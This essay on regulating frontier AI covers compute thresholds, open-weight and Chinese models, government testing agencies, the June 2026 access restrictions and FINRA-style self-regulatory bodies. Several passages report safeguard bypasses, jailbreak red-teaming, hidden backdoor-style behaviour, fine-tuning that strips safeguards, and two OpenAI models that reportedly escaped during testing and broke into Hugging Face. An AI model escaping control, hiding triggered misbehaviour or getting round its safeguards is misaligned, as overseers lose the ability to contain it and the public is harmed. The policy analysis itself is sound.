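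A threshold may be off by a factor of three after a year, and legislatures often move too slowly to keep it current. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a common solution, in which the statute sets a basic definition and an agency issues and updates a more specific one. Similarly, Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient.

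Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce should set thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The official should take account of advances in efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill allows only increases. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a given capability would need one-ninth as much computation after two years.

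There is some justification for letting an official raise a law's thresholds but not lower them. Legislators may not want an unelected official to extend the law to new companies, and the limit stops incumbents from persuading the official to bring in their smaller competitors. However, the evidence of industry influence in AI policy consists mostly of efforts to weaken rules, and this limit lets the official change thresholds only in ways that weaken the law. It would be safer to let the official move thresholds in either direction and require the same published evidence for each.

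Thomas considers which developers should be covered by a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded private body that would write and enforce rules for frontier developers under a government supervisor. He would start with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and eventually replace it with a capability test. The supervisor would control the threshold, with technical advice from the industry body, because membership determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so incumbents would have an interest in setting the threshold to suit themselves.

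Incumbents could gain from moving the coverage threshold in either direction. A low threshold would make small rivals share the costs, while a high one would keep them from voting on rules that they will have to follow as they grow. Thomas wants the threshold to include start-ups that train new frontier models so that they have a say, and believes the costs of taking part are tiny compared with the cost of computation. That argument is convincing for a start-up with $500 million to spend, but less so for the developers with smaller budgets that a capability test would eventually cover.

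Thomas notes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any public supervisor will be open to political control. A president could raise the threshold to exempt an ally's company or designate a critic's company as covered. Public control of the threshold makes it harder for incumbents to write the definition, but the supervisor would still need written criteria and court review.

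### Models that nobody sells

Open-weight models are a difficult case for any testing law because the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model from people who have already copied the weights. Testing therefore has to happen before release and measure what the model can do after a user removes the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act partly recognises this. Under the bill, releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new report. The EU exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but does not exempt models above its upper threshold.

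These rules work for a developer that a court can reach. A foreign company that posts its weights online and sells nothing in America has little reason to obey an American testing law. A company that downloads and adapts the model may have no duty either, because California counts a company as a frontier developer only if it uses 10^26 FLOP of its own. An American business could therefore take a foreign frontier model, remove its safeguards with a little extra training and sell access to it without becoming a frontier developer.

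Thomas would put the responsibility on the businesses that use the model. A cloud company or other deployer could offer an open-weight model only if the model appeared on a public registry. The supervisor would maintain the registry and test models for it at public expense. If a model failed, a company could propose a fix and pay for another test. Each deployer would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not adapted the model in ways that weakened its safeguards or increased its dangerous abilities.

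The main advantage of public testing is that one test serves every business that wants to use a model. If 200 businesses each had to pay for a $5 million evaluation of the same model, they would have to spend $1 billion in total, and the smallest would give up. Public testing removes that barrier and prevents incumbents from deciding whether free competitors to their own products are safe.

The proposal has practical problems. Competitors could use an approved model for free, so each business might wait for another to pay to fix one that failed. Large cloud companies have the strongest reason to pay because they can sell access to many customers, but Google and Microsoft also develop their own models and may prefer to sell those. The registry would also have to keep up with new versions. A model that waits six months for a test may be obsolete when it passes, and a supervisor with too few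 testers could cause delays that amount to a ban. Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so even an honest deployer may not know whether its declaration is true.

A more basic limit is that criminals will not consult the registry. Thomas accepts that no system will stop a determined user from getting a foreign model. He expects regulation to cover businesses better than individuals, and argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. This is plausible for accidents, such as a bank's AI agent following a fraudster's instructions, but much less so for deliberate attacks, which need only one person with a copy of the weights. A government worried mainly about attackers would do more good by using the test results to warn hospitals and software companies about what the model can do.

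Foreign models that stay on their developer's servers are easier to regulate. Thomas would forbid American cloud hosts and resellers to provide one until the industry body had certified the version on offer. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them because, he says, foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for some of the testing. Even so, American developers would be voting in a body that certifies their foreign competitors' products, and they would have an obvious temptation to be strict. Giving this task to the public supervisor, as Thomas does for open-weight models, would reduce the conflict of interest. In the long run he favours having each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals, but this requires more trust than the United States and China have in each other.

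### Chinese models and the gain to American incumbents

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, and found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They called this use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

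There are several safety reasons for such restrictions, and they justify different rules. A model may have weak safeguards, but an evaluation can detect these whatever country the model comes from. A developer may also have trained the model to behave badly only in rare circumstances, for example by writing insecure code for a military customer. Testers could easily miss this, so it is reasonable to consider a model's origin when the customer is an army or an electricity grid. The same risk is a poor reason to stop a company from running a Chinese model on its own servers to sort restaurant reviews. Finally, a company that depends on Chinese models for its products would be in difficulty if it could no longer get new versions.

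American developers would benefit from restrictions whether or not any of these reasons is sound. The economist Baker (2026) writes in *The Silicon Valley-Chinese AI Football Game is Tied 28-28* that Chinese companies typically charge less than a fifth of the American price for the text their models process, and often less than a tenth. At a fifth of the price, a business that spends $1 million a year on a Chinese model would pay $5 million for the same use from an American developer. If a ban covered the whole economy, some businesses would pay the difference and others would use less AI. Such a ban would therefore be worth far more to the leading American firms than anything they could hope to gain from the compliance costs of a testing law.

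Restrictions could also reduce safety. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a July 2026 break-in by two of OpenAI's models, according to Sebastian Mallaby, host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. A broad ban would have denied Hugging Face this tool.

The scope of a rule is the best evidence of whether its purpose is safety or protectionism. A safety rule would apply the same test to American and Chinese open-weight models, admit any model that passed, and consider origin only where a hidden flaw could do exceptional harm. A rule that kept Chinese models out of ordinary businesses even after they had passed would look much more like protectionism. The House chairs' recommendations mostly fit a safety purpose because they are limited to government work and sensitive infrastructure, although federal contract work includes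 many routine tasks. The chairs' support for American open models is also evidence against protectionism, because those models would compete with the paid products of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The problem may change before Congress acts. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable. American businesses could then use new Chinese frontier models only through an online service, which regulators can control through hosts and resellers. But models that people have already downloaded would remain in use, and open-weight developers could still catch up with today's frontier as the computation needed to match it falls.

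## Testing by a government agency

CAISI in the United States and AISI in the United Kingdom test frontier models under voluntary agreements, so neither can make a developer cooperate. Governments have resources that private evaluators lack, such as classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons, but they depend on the developers for models and technical skill.

### What the two agencies can and cannot do

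In the weeks before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). UK AISI also measures how well models can carry out attacks. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI tools broke UK AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

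No statute in either country requires a developer to hand over a model before release, fix what the testers find or wait for their results. No statute requires the agencies to publish those results either. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that the British institute could not get some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the previous year's summit. A minister has since told Parliament that the institute engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos (Westminster Brief). Access has therefore probably improved, although a company can "engage" without allowing a full test.

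Each thing the agencies need from developers gives the developers some influence. An agency may worry that if it publishes a harsh report, it will get the next model late or have fewer days to test it. Its officials might then soften their wording without anyone asking them to.

Staffing creates a similar dependence. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, that a credible evaluator has to hire people who have worked at frontier developers because the expertise barely exists elsewhere. Some of these people will expect to return to those developers.

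CAISI's $15 million budget, less than a fifth of what the Institute for Progress thinks it needs, makes both problems worse. Khan expects specialist staff and classified computing facilities to cost more than running the tests, which need far less computation than training a model. A developer that wants weak testing can therefore lobby to keep the agency's budget small without trying to change its legal powers.

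Khan thinks companies gain their most lasting influence by helping to write the tests, because whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that the agencies need the companies' technical advice, but wants the agencies to publish their methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text.

### Two proposals for a stronger agency

OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for federal testing in June 2026. Khan's commentary covers OpenAI's plan, released on 2 June. The plan would make CAISI a permanent institution and, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response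 to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan observes that this requirement would be weakest when the agency had the most models to test. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at a time, each evaluation takes 30 days, and the deadline is also 30 days. If five developers submit models in the same week, three of them can go on sale without a completed evaluation.

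The rule for missed deadlines also affects whether developers want the agency to be well funded. Developers lose nothing from a staff shortage if a missed deadline means automatic release, but they have good reason to ask Congress for a larger agency budget if the model has to wait. However, a long wait would do the most harm to an entrant with a single product. Khan suggests a time-limited extension, which would give the agency more time to finish without letting it hold a model indefinitely.

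Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a different plan on 10 June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

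The details are in the company's Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic (2026) would let an agency act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

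The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests making the agency go to court for these remedies, forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk, and requiring it to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei's plan as creating an agency that could block releases from its first day. Anthropic's framework is more cautious. It lets policymakers start with a lighter approach and requires an outside evaluator to review the developer's risk reports regularly, but not to examine each model before release. A dangerous model could therefore already be on sale when the evaluator reports on it, although the framework does provide the power to act. OpenAI's plan would have the government test models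 before release but give it no power to act on the results. Congress could combine OpenAI's testing before release with Anthropic's enforcement power.

When Amodei's essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework's scope counts against that accusation, because it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that earns $20 million and spends $500 million a year would be exempt, although the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer if it had trained a frontier model.

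Khan also questions why OpenAI's plan relies partly on private assessors. With only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner, and would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. This argument is strong now but will weaken if the number of frontier models grows as fast as some projections suggest.

### The restrictions of June 2026

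On 12 June, days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, including those who worked for Anthropic. To comply, the company switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

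The concern seems to have come from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of the research, also found no risk beyond those of other public models.

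Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers approved by the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Lutnick about the release two days earlier. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

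Both restrictions ended after talks between company executives and officials. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the limits on Anthropic's two models on 30 June after a review. Anthropic's customers had been without them for 18 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after its limited release. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process, although the White House denied having approved it.

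There is some evidence that the government favoured the company with better political access. Anthropic got no warning and lost products that were already on sale, while OpenAI negotiated a staged release. Amodei's relations with the administration were worse than Altman's. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about military uses of AI, and David Sacks publicly blamed Amodei for alarming officials about Mythos. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, adds that if hacking ability justified the restriction, other developers with similar models should have received letters too.

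But OpenAI faced restrictions despite its better relations. Anthropic also took part in the talks, and got its models back nine days before GPT-5.6 became public. The companies' circumstances differed too, since Fable was already in use when Amazon reported the bypass, whereas OpenAI had not yet released its model and could delay it. The episode does not look like an attack by a rival, because Amazon had a commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

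Two cases are too few to show whether officials favoured OpenAI. A better test would be to try Amazon's method on both Fable and GPT-5.5. If both models gave equally dangerous help and the government restricted only Fable, favouritism would be much more likely. Proving capture would also require evidence that OpenAI had sought the difference in treatment.

The case against unwritten discretion holds even without proof of favouritism. The government had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify restrictions, and a source told Axios that such a standard might have prevented the export controls. Without one, a company had to persuade officials in private, which is easier for a chief executive who can reach the Commerce Secretary than for the founder of a start-up. Earlier cooperation did not protect Anthropic, because the government had helped to test Fable before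 its release, yet the department that houses CAISI then restricted the model without telling the company what had changed.

### Britain's dispute over a testing law

In Britain, the argument is about whether a law would improve or worsen the government's access to models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, praised UK AISI's expertise but stressed that it is "not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, demand evidence of safety before release and halt deployment.

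The committee also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation the institute depends on, and this is a reason to give the new powers to a separate regulator. Developers could then keep working with UK AISI as a scientific partner. However, the regulator would need some evidence of its own. If it relied entirely on the institute, a developer might tell the institute no more than it would tell the regulator.

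In a BBC interview on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent testing before release. He said that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried. Constantin cites a report in The Guardian that officials also fear a new regulator could cause UK AISI to lose its early access to American tools. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

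Developers seem unlikely to withdraw completely from Britain if the duty is modest. For a developer that earned $500 million a year there, a $5 million test would cost 1% of its British revenue. The EU's testing duty did not deter OpenAI from signing the Code of Practice, but the EU is a larger market and lets developers test their own models. A British law that required outside tests and allowed officials to block a release would place a heavier burden on developers for access to fewer customers, so some might launch later in Britain.

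Britain can lose access to foreign models even if it passes no law. The American directive in June applied to foreign nationals everywhere, so British users lost Fable and Mythos although Parliament had done nothing. Reynolds is right that Britain depends on models built abroad, but Washington makes some of the decisions that matter most to its access.

According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government also proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If a duty to test could drive developers away, so could this power, and companies would find its use harder to predict.

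The officials' fears resemble those of a regulator that gives way to a company's threat. But the reports describe only the officials' concern, not a threat by any developer to end UK AISI's access. The concern may also be sound, because an institute cannot protect anyone by testing models it cannot obtain.

### Making an agency harder to capture

A legal right of access would do most to reduce an agency's dependence on developers, because the agency could publish a harsh report without risking its access to the next model. The law would have to specify how early the agency gets the model, how long it can test it and whether it can switch off the safeguards. Otherwise a developer could comply by supplying a restricted version two days before launch. Anthropic's proposal to treat inadequate time or access as a violation would help, particularly if the testers could report such violations publicly.

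Charging developers fees could protect the agency's budget from lobbying. If five developers equally shared the $84 million that the Institute for Progress recommends for CAISI, each would pay $16.8 million a year. That is about 0.17% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 84% for an entrant earning $20 million, so the fees should rise with revenue. They should also be compulsory and the same whether a model passes or fails, so that no developer can punish the agency by withholding payment. Congress could still cut the fees, but it would no longer have to find the money in the general budget each year.

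Higher pay would make the agency less reliant on borrowed engineers. OpenAI's plan would let CAISI hire quickly and offer competitive salaries, but Khan doubts that the proposed hiring powers would close the pay gap with industry. Paying 100 specialists an extra $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, which is more than CAISI's current budget but less than a quarter of the recommended one. One argument for an industry-funded body under public supervision is that industry salaries are hard for a government agency to match.

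Limits on moving to industry are harder to design. A long ban would discourage many of the people the agency needs from joining, since few employers outside the industry want their skills. It would also conflict with OpenAI's proposal for temporary tours of duty in government, because an engineer on a two-year tour usually expects to return to industry. Barring these engineers from evaluating their former employer's models is not enough, because they may be just as biased when they evaluate a competitor's. They could help build the tests while permanent staff judge the results. For permanent staff, a shorter ban on joining a company whose model they recently evaluated would be a reasonable compromise, especially if the agency paid them during it.

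Published reasons and a right of appeal would address the problems of June 2026 most directly. Officials would have had to tell Anthropic what they had found and why the same finding did not apply to other models. Where the evidence was classified, they could have published a summary and shown a judge the rest. However, a rich developer can use appeals to exhaust a small agency, and a dangerous model may stay on sale during the appeal. Anthropic's framework suggests that in an emergency the agency could impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

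## Testing by an industry-funded body under public supervision

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is funded by its industry and supervised by government. It can pay industry salaries and does not depend on Congress for its budget, so it avoids the two main weaknesses of an agency such as CAISI. The United States already uses SROs for securities brokers, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. The danger is that companies will control their own regulator, so an SRO for AI has to use the developers' knowledge without letting them decide how strict the tests are.

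### How FINRA works

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every brokerage firm has to join, and FINRA has more than 3,000 members (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

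FINRA can put a minor rule change into effect as soon as it publishes the change. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the SEC can reverse the change during that time. A major change first needs public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. Penalties range from fines to a permanent ban from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

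When Congress set up the system in 1934, the exchanges largely governed themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power over rules and disciplinary decisions (Cato Institute essay, August 2026). Later, in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that wanted to block a model's release would probably face similar demands for government review.

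### FINRA's record

The worst scandal in this system was collusion among dealers on Nasdaq, a stock market then run by FINRA's predecessor. In the early 1990s the dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many large companies they avoided the odd eighths. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price to at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5 cents, so an investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares paid $125 more. After the practice came to light in 1994, the SEC required more diverse governing boards, with seats reserved for the public.

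More recent criticism is that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. For example, if compliance costs a firm $10 million a year and ignoring the rules carries a 50% chance each year of a $5 million fine, ignoring them costs only $2.5 million a year on average. Such a fine would deter an AI developer even less if releasing a model 30 days early gained it $164 million in sales.

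Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which studied FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labelled no firm in the first year, while SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities disputes, so it may be inclined to find fault, but FINRA's failure to use the power for a year is a bad sign even if SLCG's count is too high.

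A government agency might not have done better. The SEC itself missed Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud despite several tip-offs. Thomas reports that the SEC has repeatedly compared SROs with the alternatives and concluded that their expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risks of capture and protectionism. However, the SEC was partly judging its own work as supervisor.

An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, so supervisors could watch each one much more closely than the SEC can watch 3,000 brokers. But each member would also have far more influence. If all members paid equal fees, a FINRA member would provide about 0.03% of the budget, while each of twelve AI developers would provide 8.3%.

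### The proposals of 2026

Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June in its framework for federal regulation, calling it FARO. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan. Developers would fund a standards body and at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

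The plan was popular with the companies it would regulate. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Some opponents of regulation also supported it. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of using safety rules for regulatory capture, preferred such a body to direct government regulation. The developers had just been through the improvised restrictions of June and wanted predictable rules, which could explain their support. But an SRO would also give them seats on their regulator's board, which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's plan for federal testing offered.

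Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but asked for a precise timetable for making them mandatory. Without one, the developers could help decide whether the tests had ever proved "effective", and so whether they would become mandatory.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the government, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Bloomberg, republished in Claims Journal, 2026). An independent regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set safety standards. Wall Street's role could be a useful check because banks lose money when a model helps criminals break into their systems, which gives them a reason to want strict cyber tests. They have less reason to care about biological weapons, and several of them also earn fees from financing AI companies.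 The article left open which tests the regulator would use and who would pay for the regulator.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create an SRO for the leading developers, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September, Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), and the developers signed their voluntary accord. At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A body with the power to stop a release therefore looks unlikely soon unless Congress creates it.

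### Four defences against capture

In July Thomas published the most detailed design for an AI SRO. Different parts of it address different kinds of capture.

A majority of independent governors should stop the developers from passing weak rules by voting together. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas recommends a similar margin of two or three seats. That margin is thin, because if all 10 industry governors on a board like FINRA's vote together, they need only two of the 12 public governors to win.

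The board's process for choosing independent members also favours industry. Under Thomas's design, a candidate needs the support of most industry governors and most of the sitting independents. He wants governors whom the developers respect, and a regulator works better when companies trust its judgement. But five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate they expected to be strict. The board would then fill with people acceptable to industry, without anyone breaking a rule. It would be better to let industry governors object publicly to a candidate but not veto one.

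Electing the industry governors helps defend against a single company that wants rules to hurt its rivals. In his April article, Thomas gave each member company a seat. By July he preferred that members elect a smaller number of industry governors, because a candidate who needs votes from several competitors cannot openly serve just one. Elections do less to protect new entrants. If twelve developers fill each seat by a simple majority, seven established ones can choose every industry governor. Thomas does not specify how the votes would work, but reserving a seat for smaller members would help.

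A levy on computing providers would make it harder for developers to threaten the body's funding. The providers would pass the cost on to everyone who buys computing, so no developer could punish the body by withholding a fee. Congress would set the levy's limits as a percentage of spending on computing, with a minimum to prevent the industry from underfunding the body and a maximum to prevent the body from growing without restraint. If spending on computing in the United States were $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.2% would raise $200 million, enough to pay for 200 specialists at the $1 million a year that Thomas expects each to cost.

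The levy needs careful drafting because some of the largest developers own their data centres. A levy charged only on sales of computing would miss a model that Google trains on its own chips, but would raise costs for an entrant that rents chips from Google.

The last defence is against inaction, because Thomas expects that the body would otherwise write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. He would let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a fixed deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Existing supervisors have parts of this power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the SRO for the electricity grid, to propose a standard on a particular matter, but Thomas notes that it cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC can change FINRA's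 rules itself.

This threat works only if the supervisor can write a competent rule. Thomas would build the supervisor out of CAISI, whose small budget and dependence on borrowed expertise are among the reasons for creating an SRO. If developers knew that the supervisor lacked the staff to write a test for biological weapons, they could safely ignore its deadline. So although an SRO reduces the number of experts the government needs, the government still has to hire some.

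Thomas applies the same principle to enforcement, so the supervisor could act directly against a developer and punish the SRO for failing to enforce its rules. He also expects members to want their rivals inspected, since each rule burdens some developers more than others. This rivalry could make the body less lenient than FINRA, but it could equally lead established developers to demand the most thorough inspections for newcomers.

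### Protection from presidents

Thomas also claims that an SRO's board is now better protected from the president than the leaders of a federal agency are. Since the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss those leaders at will, but not the governors of an SRO, because it is a private non-profit body. Under Thomas's design, only the board could remove its members, who would serve overlapping terms of more than four years.

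This arrangement offers some protection, but the president would still control the supervisor, which could reject rules, refuse to approve the budget and veto new governors. A president who wanted to help an ally's company could have the supervisor send back every rule that company disliked. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons, stay within subjects listed in the law and answer to the courts. These limits would make interference slower and more visible, an improvement on the unpublished criteria and private negotiations of June.

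The Constitution also makes it difficult to give the board much more independence, because Congress cannot hand coercive power to a private body without keeping it under public control. According to the Cato Institute's essay, loose supervision leaves a private body using public power without enough accountability, while close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that an SRO was supposed to avoid.

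Cato proposes splitting the work among several private bodies, each with one subject and one supervising agency. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might supervise a body for cyber risks, and the health department one for biological risks. CAISI would set common minimum standards, and only federal agencies could penalise a developer or suspend a model. This would put experts in charge of each subject and give less power to any one board. However, a general-purpose model would need several sets of tests, and the extra fees and waiting would be hardest on an entrant with one product. Cato would also let evaluators compete, and acknowledges that developers might then choose the least demanding one.

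Shielding the board from presidents also shields it from voters. If the developers captured the board, a new president elected on a promise to fix it could not dismiss its members. Conservatives have made a similar complaint about existing SROs. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier article in the same newspaper that called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state", though the 2026 article says an AI version may be the best option available. Congress could reduce the problem by letting a court remove governors for serious misconduct or neglect.

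### Money, access and the rest of the law

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable but doubt that the composition of its board can make it independent. They warn of "composition drift", in which the interests of the public's representatives change until the board no longer puts the public first. For example, a professor on the board might start advising an AI investment fund without any business relationship with a member company. Annual disclosure of income and investments would reveal this, but not the gradual adoption of the industry's outlook.

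Nguyen and colleagues also compare an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would therefore let industry fund only shared testing equipment and allow no money from AI companies to influence the standards that define a safe model.

The comparison with credit rating agencies applies less to an SRO than to private evaluators that compete for developers' business. A company that disliked its credit rating could switch agencies, but a developer could not choose a different SRO. If payment is also compulsory, the developer has no way to reward a lenient result. Nguyen and colleagues are still right that funding can affect standards in subtler ways. Staff whose salaries depend on a levy on computing might hesitate to recommend a rule that would sharply reduce purchases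 of computing.

Their objection about access is stronger. Developers currently decide what outside testers may see, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Hassabis's plan would begin with the same arrangement, so a developer could withdraw from the tests after a harsh report. Nguyen and colleagues would make each developer commit to several years of both funding and access, including access to models it uses only internally. Internal models matter because the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped during testing. A check 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent that.

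The body could also become a target for spies, since it would have early access to every leading model, and the government might want to classify some of its findings. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which results are public, which only the developer sees and which are secret. Otherwise officials may classify more and more, and the public would lose its best way to notice that the tests had become too easy.

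In an article for the progressive Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises for AI, Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele warns against a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. In the companion article *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

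Thomas's SRO would cover only catastrophic risks, so it would not by itself replace laws on jobs, privacy or copyright. But the politics of the proposal support Steele's concern. Thomas presents an SRO as a bargain in which supporters of AI safety get binding rules and opponents of regulation get preemption of state laws. If the SRO were weak, preemption would prevent Illinois from using its audit requirement to make up for the failure. Congress could keep state laws in force until the SRO had adopted and enforced equivalent rules, so that developers would have to wait for preemption if they delayed the rules.

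### What rivals may discuss and agree

An SRO brings competitors together to discuss products they have not yet released, which creates a problem under competition law. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing and dividing up customers as illegal regardless of any benefits. With most other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The table roughly shows how this would probably apply to safety cooperation without a special exemption.

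| What competitors share or agree | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A description of a new attack or jailbreak | Low | Helps each company fix its product without affecting prices or sales |
| Methods for testing models | Low, if others can use them | Becomes riskier if the group uses the test to exclude a rival |
| Detailed results for unreleased models | Moderate | Reveals how strong a rival's next product will be |
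| Planned release dates | High | Lets each company decide whether it needs to hurry |
| An agreement to delay releases | High | Directly limits what customers can buy |

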